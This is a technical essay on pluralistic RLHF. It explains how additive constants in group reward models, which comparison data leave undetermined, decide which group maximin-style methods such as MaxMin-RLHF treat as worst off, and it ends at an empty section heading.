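# Setting the zero point of group rewards when fine-tuning for the worst-off group

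## What comparison data reveal, and what a worst-off rule needs to know

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model towards the answers that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and a second model learns from many such picks to score answers. Sometimes groups of people disagree systematically. Patients and doctors, for example, may want different things from a medical answer. A developer can then learn a separate score for each group and look for the language model whose lowest group score is as high as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes this approach.

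When people pick the better of two answers, their choices show how the answers compare but not how good either one is. Helping the worst-off group requires first knowing which group that is, and that depends on the level of each group's reward. Comparisons do not provide these levels, so they have to come from somewhere else.

### From picks to rewards

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring responses more likely.

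It helps to think of a language model as a policy, written π, which gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. Call the model that comes out of the first step the starting model, π_ref. The last step then has the following objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

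The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

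The reward model itself rests on a formula much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors in a tournament; Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. For two responses to a prompt it reads:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

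If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator picks y1 is 50%. If y1's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible.

Now add some amount C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, and put the new rewards into the formula:

σ([r(x, y1) + C(x)] − [r(x, y2) + C(x)]) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

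The constant cancels, so the old and new rewards give the same prediction for every pair. They therefore fit any set of picks equally well, and collecting more picks of this kind cannot show which is right. For example, rewards of 5 and 4 for two answers give the same prediction as rewards of −100 and −101.

When there is only one reward function, the choice of C(x) does not affect the optimal policy. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies that quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent. Developers have been free to set the constant for convenience, and they often shift rewards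 to average zero on each prompt, which reduces their variance.

### How many constants are free

The constant depends on the prompt x because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. They don't compare recipes with letters of apology, for example, so the rewards for recipes can all shift by the same amount without changing the rewards for letters.

Even within one prompt there may be more than one free constant. Picture each response as a dot, with a line between two dots whenever an annotator has compared them. If lines run from A to B and from B to C, the score gap between A and C follows from the other two gaps, and only one constant remains free for all three. But if annotators compared only A with B and C with D, the data don't determine the level of either pair, or how far apart the two pairs are. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025)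 gives the general rule that each connected group of dots needs one extra condition. Statisticians usually supply it by setting one item's score to zero or by making all the scores sum to zero. Fang and colleagues report that the second convention has been recommended because it minimises variance, which is a good statistical reason but has no bearing on whether anyone is well off.

The comparison data used in reward modelling are sparse. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with data from a public arena where people vote between chatbots. The arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an annotator typically compares each response with only one other, once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons. If every response had its own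 independent score, these comparisons would link responses only within separate pairs. The score of a response that won its only comparison would also have no finite best estimate, since raising it would always improve the fit.

Reward models avoid this because a neural network computes the score from features of the text, and what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Sun and colleagues show that such a network can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. The network also returns a definite score for every response to every prompt, and these scores set reward levels whether or not the picks determined them.

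The levels are apparently not entirely noise. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to 378 different prompts, and checked the selection against human ratings of helpfulness. It then subtracted from each score a baseline for its prompt, the mean score of other, separately generated answers. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it changed between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the prompt-level part of these scores held some information about quality, although the training formula did not require it to. This is somewhat reassuring for filtering data with one reward model, but much less so for comparing the outputs of two reward models, each trained on a different group's picks, because the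 experiment did not test whether a 3 from one model matches a 3 from the other.

### Several groups, several rewards

The reason to train two reward models is that a single model trained on comparisons from people who disagree already settles their disagreement in a particular way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, such a model ranks each response by how often a random annotator would prefer it to a random alternative, which is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count.

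*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how pooling comparisons across groups loses information. Half the population has rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and the other half has rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits evenly, so there is no reason to choose the compromise B over A or C. If the two halves are kept separate, B can be identified as the only answer that leaves neither half with zero.

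Suppose each group g has its own group reward r_g(x, y), learned from that group's choices, and let the group value V_g(π) be the average group reward of the responses that policy π produces. Each group reward has its own free constants C_g(x), which, averaged over prompts, add the same number c_g to the group's value for every policy. The data contain no comparisons between groups. An annotator in group 1 can say that she prefers A to B, but she isn't asked whether she is happier with A than someone in group 2 is with C, and it is not obvious how she could answer.

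To arrive at one policy, a developer needs a rule for combining the group values. Four are standard:

- The sum, or utilitarian rule, picks the policy with the highest V_1(π) + … + V_n(π).
- Maximin picks the policy whose lowest group value is highest. It is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied his principle to what he called primary goods, such as income and wealth, and not to welfare.
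- Leximin starts like maximin and breaks ties by looking at the second-lowest value, then the third-lowest, and so on. Between values of (1, 2) and (1, 5) maximin is indifferent, and leximin takes the second.
- The Nash product picks the policy with the highest V_1(π) × … × V_n(π). It makes sense only if no value is negative.

Suppose there are two groups and one prompt, the model must choose a single answer, and we ignore the KL penalty. We change the rewards from the three-answer case slightly so that one answer clearly has the highest sum. Group 1's rewards for A, B and C are now 2, 1.5 and 0, and group 2's are 0, 1 and 1.5. The table shows the effect of adding 4 to all of one group's rewards.

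| Constant added | Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 1.5 | 1 | **2.5** | **1** | **1.5** |
| | C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to group 1 | A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 5.5 | 1 | **6.5** | 1 | 5.5 |
| | C | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | **1.5** | **6** |
| 4 to group 2 | A | 2 | 4 | 6 | **2** | **8** |
| | B | 1.5 | 5 | **6.5** | 1.5 | 7.5 |
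| | C | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

The sum selects B in all three blocks, because adding 4 to one group's rewards raises every answer's total by 4 and leaves their order unchanged. Maximin selects B, then C, then A. When group 1 gets the extra 4, group 2 is worse off under every answer, so maximin selects group 2's favourite. When group 2 gets it instead, maximin selects group 1's favourite. Leximin agrees with maximin here because there are no ties to break, and the Nash product happens to switch in the same way. Yet in all three blocks group 1 prefers A to B 62% of the time and group 2 prefers B to A 73% of the time, so the same choices by the same annotators could have come from any of the three.

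The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons (person i under x is at least as well off as person j under y) from unit comparisons (i's gain from one change is so many times j's gain from another). A utilitarian sum requires only unit comparisons, because adding a different constant to each person's welfare doesn't change how the sum ranks the options. Maximin requires level comparisons, which such shifts can change. Bradley–Terry data leave each group's rewards open to a separate shift, so collecting more of them can't provide the level comparisons that a worst-off rule requires.

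A developer can avoid the problem by assuming that all parties share a zero point. Zhong and colleagues write every party's reward as a linear function of features of the text plus a constant C_0, large enough to keep all values positive. They note that C_0 cancels from every comparison and that a different C_0 may lead to a different chosen policy. Under maximin, however, the size of C_0 makes no difference, because it raises every party's reward equally. The result depends instead on using the same C_0 for all parties, which is an assumption about how well off they are relative to one another. Their choices in the comparisons can neither confirm nor refute it.

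We can set each group's zero by choosing an anchor a_g, a level that we subtract from group g's value before comparing groups. Maximin then maximizes the smallest gain, V_g(π) − a_g, instead of the smallest raw value. If the anchor comes from the same reward model, for instance as the score of some fixed answer, the constant c_g appears in both terms and cancels. The comparison then depends on the choice of anchor instead of an arbitrary number, and people can at least argue about that choice.

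An anchor sets the zero of a group's reward scale but not its unit. The logistic formula measures rewards in log-odds, so a gap of 1 between two answers means the odds that the group prefers the first are about 2.7 to 1. A group whose members choose erratically or disagree with each other will therefore have small gaps even if a great deal is at stake for them. Comparing its gains with another group's assumes that a unit of reward represents the same benefit in both groups, wherever the zeros are set.

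## How MaxMin-RLHF picks the worst-off group, and where its constants come from

MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by their raw values, without subtracting an anchor. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give it this objective:

maximise over π: min_g V_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest value and improving the model for that group. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group has the lowest value. Only the search for the lowest value depends on the reward models' additive constants.

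### The algorithm step by step

The developer needs to know in advance only how many groups to look for, not who belongs to each. Each group starts with its own reward model, and the expectation-maximisation algorithm then alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities each reward model gives to an annotator's picks, and assigns the annotator to the model with the highest product. Suppose an annotator made three comparisons. One model gives her picks probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.336 and 0.12, so she joins the first model's group. The assignment is "hard", meaning that she belongs entirely to that group. In the second step, each reward model trains on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. The algorithm repeats the two steps until it converges.

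Neither step can detect an additive constant, because both rely only on Bradley–Terry probabilities, from which the constant cancels.

The language model then goes through a loop:

1. Estimate each group's value V_g(π) under the current policy.
2. Select the group with the lowest value.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a response more likely if it scored better than expected. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards raises the expected score by the same amount, so once PPO's estimate of that score has adjusted, the constant no longer affects the update.

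Adding a constant to one group's rewards does affect the selection. If the current values are 0.8 for group 1 and 1.1 for group 2, the loop selects group 1. Adding 0.5 to all of group 1's rewards raises its value to 1.3, so the loop selects group 2 instead, and the next update moves the policy towards group 2's preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe any step, in the main text or the appendix, that puts the reward models on a common level before the loop compares them, and they don't link to any code. Their implementation may still have included such a step. RLHF software often rescales rewards, but rescaling inside the PPO update would come too late to affect which group is selected. Their theoretical analysis avoids the problem because it measures a group's shortfall (its "alignment gap") as the difference between two values for the same group, so the constant cancels.

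### What the experiments measured

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews from IMDb. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the data, preferred whichever continuation a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and the minority group preferred the shorter one. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

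This is a fairly easy test of the constants, because a review can be both short and positive. If one policy is best for both groups, it maximises the lowest value whatever the constants are. The constants matter more when improving the model for one group makes it worse for the other.

The second experiment involved sharper conflicts. Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the annotators. They set up three pairs of groups with opposite instructions:

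- One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow.
- One group wanted concise answers, and the other wanted all the background information.
- One group wanted friendly, funny answers, and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. On all three pairs, expectation-maximisation had sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

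For comparison, the researchers trained single reward models on data in which the first group of a pair outnumbered the second by up to 10 to 1. On the first pair, accuracy in predicting the second group's picks fell from 70% with equal numbers to 42% at 10 to 1, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%.

GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

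| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

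At a 10:1 ratio, single-reward training left all three minorities below 50%, while MaxMin kept every group above 54%. But the MaxMin models seem to have learned from evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where MaxMin is ahead for all six groups by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. If each of the 50 prompts counts once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The consistent lead across all six groups is somewhat stronger evidence.

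The evaluation measures each group's win rate against the original model, which has a natural zero point at 50%. A group at 50% is about as well served as it was before fine-tuning, and a group below 50% is worse off. The training loop compares raw scores, which have no such point, so we can't tell from a group value of 0.8 whether the group has gained or lost. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how often the loop selected each group, so we can't tell whether it chose the groups that were furthest behind by win rate.

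### What sets the constants when nobody chooses them

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. The network turns the prompt and response into a hidden vector h of d numbers, and the final layer computes the reward as θ·h + b. The weights θ determine how much each entry of h counts, and the bias b is a single number.

The bias b is the most obvious source of a constant, but probably a minor one. It cancels from every comparison, so the training loss has zero gradient with respect to b, and gradient descent leaves b at its initial value. Many models start with b = 0 or have no bias. By default, PyTorch draws b at random between −1/√d and 1/√d, so for d = 4,096 its magnitude is at most 0.016.

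The weights θ can have a much larger effect. Hidden vectors for different responses usually share a large component μ, which adds θ·μ to every score. Comparisons constrain θ only through differences between hidden vectors. If only the final layer is trained, by plain gradient descent, every update to θ is a weighted sum of these differences, so any part of the initial θ that is orthogonal to all of them does not change.

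Suppose the entries of h are typically around 1 and the initial weights are random with a standard deviation of 1/√d. A response's score before training then has a standard deviation of about 1, and the gap between its scores from two separately initialised models has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Within one model, a reward gap of 1.4 would mean an 80% preference for the higher-scoring response. If μ makes up most of h, nearly all of the gap between the models is a difference in level, and training may leave much of it in place. The random seed could then determine which group counts as worse off.

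Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at every update, does push the constant towards a particular value. It shrinks b towards zero, since nothing else acts on b, and does the same to the parts of θ that the comparisons don't affect. But this can be very slow. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each update removes a millionth of a parameter's value, so 99.9% of it is left after 1,000 updates.

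Some developers control the level directly by adding a penalty to the training loss, such as the square of the average reward in each batch. This pulls the average towards zero without necessarily changing the gaps between scores, because the model can reduce the penalty by shifting every score by the same amount. A score of zero then means "as good as the average answer in this group's comparisons".

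This convention is reasonable for one group, but it can mislead when two groups have judged different answers. Suppose two groups have identical tastes. Group 1 compared answers from a strong model, averaging 3 in quality on their common scale, and group 2 compared answers from a weak model, averaging 1. A new answer of quality 2 gets a reward of −1 from group 1's reward model and +1 from group 2's. Maximin would treat group 1 as worse off, although both groups like the answer equally.

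### The origin of the feature space

Even when every group's reward has the same explicit constant, the levels depend on how the features are coded. In symbols, the reward that Zhong and colleagues give party m is

r_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C_0

where φ is a vector of features that all parties share, much like the hidden vector h above. The common C_0 seems to give all parties the same zero, but it does so only relative to the origin of φ. If we replace φ with φ + c, where c is any fixed vector, all of party m's rewards move by the same amount, θ_m · c. No comparison changes, but parties with different weights generally move by different amounts.

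Suppose, for example, that two parties judge film reviews. Party 1 cares only about sentiment, with a weight of 1, and party 2 cares only about brevity, with a weight of 2. A 40-word review has a sentiment score of 0.7, and C_0 is zero. If a programmer codes brevity as the unused share of a 100-word limit, it is 0.6. Party 2's reward is then 1.2 and party 1's is 0.7, so party 1 is worse off. If the programmer instead codes brevity as minus the share used, it is −0.4. Party 2's reward is then −0.8, so party 2 is worse off. The second coding subtracts 1 from brevity, which lowers party 2's reward by 2 and leaves party 1's unchanged. Both codings fit the same choices equally well.

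A neural reward model's features are learned, so the origin of its hidden vectors depends on how the underlying language model was built and trained. There is no reason to expect that origin to correspond to the same level of welfare for every group. This also limits what weight decay can achieve, because even after it has shrunk b and the unconstrained parts of θ to zero, the remaining weights still multiply features whose zero point is arbitrary.

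In the 2026 revision of their paper, Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantees are conditional on a fixed normalisation. The guarantees limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one for a given amount of data. Which policy is best depends on the coding of φ, so with a different origin the same theorem would apply to a different target.

Their 2024 version instead subtracted from each party's reward the lowest reward that any response to the prompt would give that party, and then took the lowest value or the product. A constant added to the reward, or a shift in the features, changes both terms equally and cancels. In that version they also criticised Bakker and colleagues, who in 2022 had trained a language model to find agreement among people with different views, for overlooking how much the zero points can affect what counts as an acceptable agreement.

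### Small groups and SharedRep-RLHF

The best-known criticism of MaxMin-RLHF concerns the accuracy of its reward models, not their levels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out that the group with the lowest reward may also be the smallest, which leaves its reward model with little data to learn from. When they repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes, the minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell. It needed a share of about 20% to come close to parity with the majority.

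The proposed remedy lets groups learn from each other's data where their preferences overlap. Each group's weights are θ_g = B·w_g, where the matrix B is a layer shared by all groups and trained on everyone's comparisons. The columns of B represent traits that people may value, such as brevity, and w_g is a short list of numbers, adding up to 1, for how much group g cares about each trait. If the groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

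Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the film task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the mathematics task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. Beyond that, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is for a policy trained on the true scores instead of learned rewards.

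| Minority share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helps most when the minority is very small. In mathematics, MaxMin does better once the minority reaches 15%, presumably because the group then has enough data to train its own model.

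In the film task with a 1% minority, the majority's average score under MaxMin was only 0.445, compared with 0.693 under SharedRep and 0.848 for the policy trained on true scores. This is hard to explain by a shortage of data alone, because the majority's reward model had 99% of the data. The minority's poorly trained model may have given lower scores, so that the loop kept selecting it and the policy learned from its errors. This is only a guess, because Mukherjee and colleagues don't report which group the loop selected.

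SharedRep-RLHF doesn't determine the groups' reward levels. Its rewards are linear in the features and have no separate constant, so they depend on the origin of the feature space, just as Zhong and colleagues' rewards do. Sharing a layer may reduce the problem somewhat. Shifting the features by c changes the difference between the levels of groups 1 and 2 by (w_1 − w_2)·(Bᵀc), which is small if the two groups weight the traits similarly, but such groups also have less need of a worst-off rule.

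Earlier work subtracted a fixed vector from the features. Mukherjee and colleagues leave it out for simplicity and say their results remain valid with it. That holds for their comparison between the two ways of estimating a single group's reward, because the shift cancels. But subtracting the vector can change which group is worst off, because it lowers each group's level by a different amount.

A third experiment, on conversations with an AI assistant, shows how easily arbitrary reward levels can be treated as meaningful. The researchers scored answers with two existing reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The minority's score was the helpfulness score, and the majority's was 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. With a 1% minority, MaxMin training gave average scores of −0.038 for the minority and −0.119 for the majority. Because the majority's scores were negative,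 Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the smaller group did not have the lowest reward in this setting.

However, reward models of this kind normally learn from comparisons too, so their zeros are arbitrary. If we add 1 to every harmlessness score, the majority's average rises by 0.7, to 0.581, and the minority's stays at −0.038. The simulated picks don't change, because the researchers generated them by comparing scores within each group, but the minority now has the lower reward. Even without the shift, the minority had the lower reward under the policy trained on the true scores, at 0.032 compared with 0.442 for the majority.

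The theoretical analysis has a related gap. For each group, Mukherjee and colleagues consider the policy that would be optimal if only that group mattered:

ν_g(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_g(x, y)/β) / Z_g(x)

Here Z_g(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. According to the paper's Lemma 4.1, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ν_g has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out probabilities. This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward but leaves ν_g and its entropy unchanged.

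Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting model, and β is 1. Group 1's rewards for them are 1 and 0, and group 2's are 3 and 0. The optimal policy for group 1 picks the first response 73% of the time and the one for group 2 picks it 95% of the time, so group 1's policy has the higher entropy. Group 1 also has the lower value, which matches the lemma. Adding 10 to both of group 1's rewards leaves the percentages and entropies the same, but group 2 then has the lower value under every policy.

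The error occurs where the proof drops a term. For a single prompt, a group's value minus the KL penalty can be rewritten as

V_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · [ln Z_g − KL(π ‖ ν_g)]

The proof discards ln Z_g as if it were the same for every group. But adding C to all of group g's rewards raises ln Z_g by C/β and leaves the other term on the right unchanged, so the constant is in the discarded term. The entropy instead reflects how strongly a group prefers some responses to others, compared with β. Choosing the group with the highest entropy would therefore treat the group with the weakest measured preferences as the worst off.

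Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to estimate how many comparisons are enough to identify the worst-off group. When the entropies are far apart, their estimate grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest gap between the worst-off group's entropy and any other group's, so halving the gap requires 16 times as much data. More comparisons would make the entropy estimates more precise, but they couldn't identify the group with the lowest reward, because the entropies contain no information about the constants.

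## What changing the constants can and cannot do

In the three-answer example from Zhong and colleagues, groups 1 and 2 each make up half the population and have rewards of (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1) for answers A, B and C. Maximin picks the compromise, B. If the model must always give the same answer, B is still chosen as long as the constant added to group 1's rewards is between −½ and ½. Adding 1 changes the choice to C, group 2's favourite, and subtracting 1 changes it to A.

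If the model can randomize its answers, changing the constant has a more gradual effect. The two groups' original rewards for each answer add up to 1, so V_1 + V_2 = 1 for every policy. Suppose we add a constant c between −1 and 1 to group 1's rewards. The maximin policy then satisfies V_1 + c = V_2, so group 1's original value is (1 − c)/2. Moving c from −1 to 1 takes group 1 from always getting its favourite answer to always getting its least favourite. All of these policies are equally good by the utilitarian sum.

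The example is extreme because one group can gain only what the other loses, but much of it applies to any set of groups and answers.

### Only the differences between anchors matter

The general results are easiest to state in terms of anchors. If we hold a group's anchor a_g fixed, adding a constant to the group's rewards has the same effect on its gain, V_g(π) − a_g, as lowering the anchor by that constant. Results about anchors therefore also apply to constants.

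If we raise every group's anchor by k, the lowest gain becomes

min_g [V_g(π) − a_g − k] = min_g [V_g(π) − a_g] − k

Adding the same constant k to every group's anchor lowers every policy's score by k, so the best policy doesn't change. Only the differences between anchors affect which policy is best, which leaves n − 1 numbers to choose for n groups. With two groups, the only number to choose is a_1 − a_2.

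Once a_1 − a_2 is large enough, increasing it further does not change which policy maximin picks. Group 1 has the lower gain whenever V_1(π) − V_2(π) is smaller than a_1 − a_2. If that is true of every available policy, maximin picks the best policy for group 1. In the three-answer example, this happens when the anchors differ by 1 or more. If the constants in MaxMin-RLHF were this far apart, the training loop would select the same group at every step, and developers could look for this as a warning sign.

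### Any Pareto-optimal policy can be the maximin choice

Any Pareto-optimal policy π* becomes a maximin choice if each group's anchor is set to the value that the group gets from it, a_g = V_g(π*). Every group's gain under π* is then zero. A policy with a higher lowest gain would make every group better off than under π*, which is impossible because π* is Pareto-optimal. Another policy can tie with π* only by giving every group the same value as π* does.

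Changing the anchors also can't make maximin pick a policy π when another policy π′ is better for every group. Subtracting the same anchors from both policies' rewards doesn't change which is better for each group, so π′ still has the higher minimum gain.

Changing the anchors can lead maximin to any policy that no alternative improves for every group. These include some policies that could be made better for one group without making any other group worse off, because maximin depends only on the lowest gain. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) includes a Pareto condition in its list of requirements for a fair objective, and maximin fails it. Leximin avoids the problem by breaking ties in the lowest gain.

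"Help the worst-off group" rules out very few policies until someone has set the anchors. A developer who favours one policy could measure each group's value under it, set the anchors to those values, and correctly report that the policy is best for the worst-off group. To prevent this, developers would need to choose and defend the rule for setting anchors before they see which policy ranks best under it.

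### With a KL penalty, choosing anchors amounts to choosing weights

In practice the objective also includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise over π: min_g [V_g(π) − a_g] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

We can solve this in three steps, taking a single prompt for simplicity.

1. Replace the lowest gain with a weighted average. Give each group a weight w_g of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. A weighted average of the gains is never below the lowest gain, and it equals the lowest gain if all the weight is on the worst-off group. So the lowest gain is the smallest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce.
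2. Swap the order of the two searches. The problem is now to find the policy that does best against the least favourable weights. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so a standard minimax theorem allows us to find the best policy for each set of weights first and then look for the least favourable weights.
3. Solve for the policy. For fixed weights, the problem is ordinary fine-tuning with the single reward Σ w_g r_g, which has a known solution:

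π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ w_g r_g(x, y)/β) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under this policy the objective equals β ln Z(w) − Σ w_g a_g, so the weights are those that minimize this expression. With many prompts, the average of ln Z(w) over prompts replaces ln Z(w).

A closely related problem is to find the distribution nearest to a given one, in KL divergence, among those with prescribed averages. *Connecting max-entropy with computational geometry, LP and SDP* (2026) gives a solution with the same exponential form, which is unique because ln Z is strictly convex when the functions to be averaged are linearly independent. Here, this means only one set of weights is best unless some group's reward is a combination of the others' plus a constant. Even then, the policy is unique because the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the policy.

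The derivative of β ln Z(w) with respect to w_g is V_g(π_w), so the derivative of the whole expression is the group's gain. Moving weight from a group with a higher gain to one with a lower gain therefore reduces the expression. At the minimum, no such move is possible, so all groups with positive weight have the same gain, and any group with zero weight has a gain at least as high.

Raising a group's anchor never lowers its weight. Suppose we raise group 1's anchor by δ and the best weights change from w to w′. Write F(w) for β ln Z(w). Since w was best before the change and w′ is best after it,

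F(w) − Σ w_g a_g ≤ F(w′) − Σ w′_g a_g

F(w′) − Σ w′_g a_g − δ·w′_1 ≤ F(w) − Σ w_g a_g − δ·w_1

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives w′_1 ≥ w_1. With three or more groups, the weight of any other group may rise or fall, but their total weight can't rise.

The table applies this to the three-answer case, assuming that the starting model gives each answer with probability 1/3 and that β is 0.25.

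| a_1 − a_2 | Weight on group 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 46.6% | 31.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| 0.85 or more | 1.00 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

With equal anchors, the two groups' preferences cancel and the starting model doesn't change. As group 1's anchor rises, group 1's weight also rises, until group 2 has no influence.

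A developer can reach any set of weights w by setting each anchor to V_g(π_w), because all the gains are then zero and shifting weight between groups brings no improvement. The choice of anchors therefore determines how much each group counts, so using maximin does not avoid that decision.

Setting anchors still differs from setting weights directly, because anchors fix which gains count as equal and let the weights adjust when circumstances change. Suppose a better model can please group 1 more without affecting group 2. Group 1 keeps the improvement if the weights are fixed, but if the anchors are fixed, its gain would now be higher than group 2's, so weight moves to group 2 and some of the benefit usually passes to it.

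### One average constant or one for every prompt

Because V_g averages over prompts, only the average of a group's constants, c_g, affects the comparison. If a developer instead applies maximin separately to each prompt, each constant matters.

Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes and half for letters, and that each prompt has two possible answers. One gives group 1 a reward of 1 and group 2 a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. If we apply maximin to each group's average reward over all prompts, the model can give group 1 its favourite recipes and group 2 its favourite letters, so that each group averages ½. Now add 1 to group 1's rewards for recipes and subtract 1 from its rewards for letters. These constants average to zero, so the same policy remains a maximin choice. But if we apply maximin to each prompt separately, the constants change the best policy from giving each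 group its favourite half the time on every prompt to always giving group 2's favourite recipe and group 1's favourite letter.

A weakness of averaging is that the average constant depends on the mix of prompts. If group 1's constant is 2 for recipes and 0 for letters, it averages 1 when the two are equally common and 0.4 when 80% of the prompts are letters. So changing the mix of training prompts can change which group counts as worst off, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

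There is some evidence that reward levels vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) examined Skywork, a reward model trained on comparisons, using pairs of prompts that differed in race or gender. Skywork scored the same response higher under the white and male versions. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO avoids relying on such levels by sampling several responses to a prompt, subtracting their average reward from each reward, and dividing by the standard deviation.

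Subtracting each group's average reward on each prompt before comparing groups would not help identify the worst-off group. Every group would then average zero on every prompt, so none would appear worse off than another.

Theoretical work often assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 instead of addressing where to set the zero point. Mandal and Gan make this assumption and then define the lowest value over averages. The assumption limits the constants without determining them. If a group's rewards for a prompt run from 0.2 to 0.5, we can add 0.5 to all of them, or subtract 0.2, and stay within the range.

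### Which rules survive which rescalings

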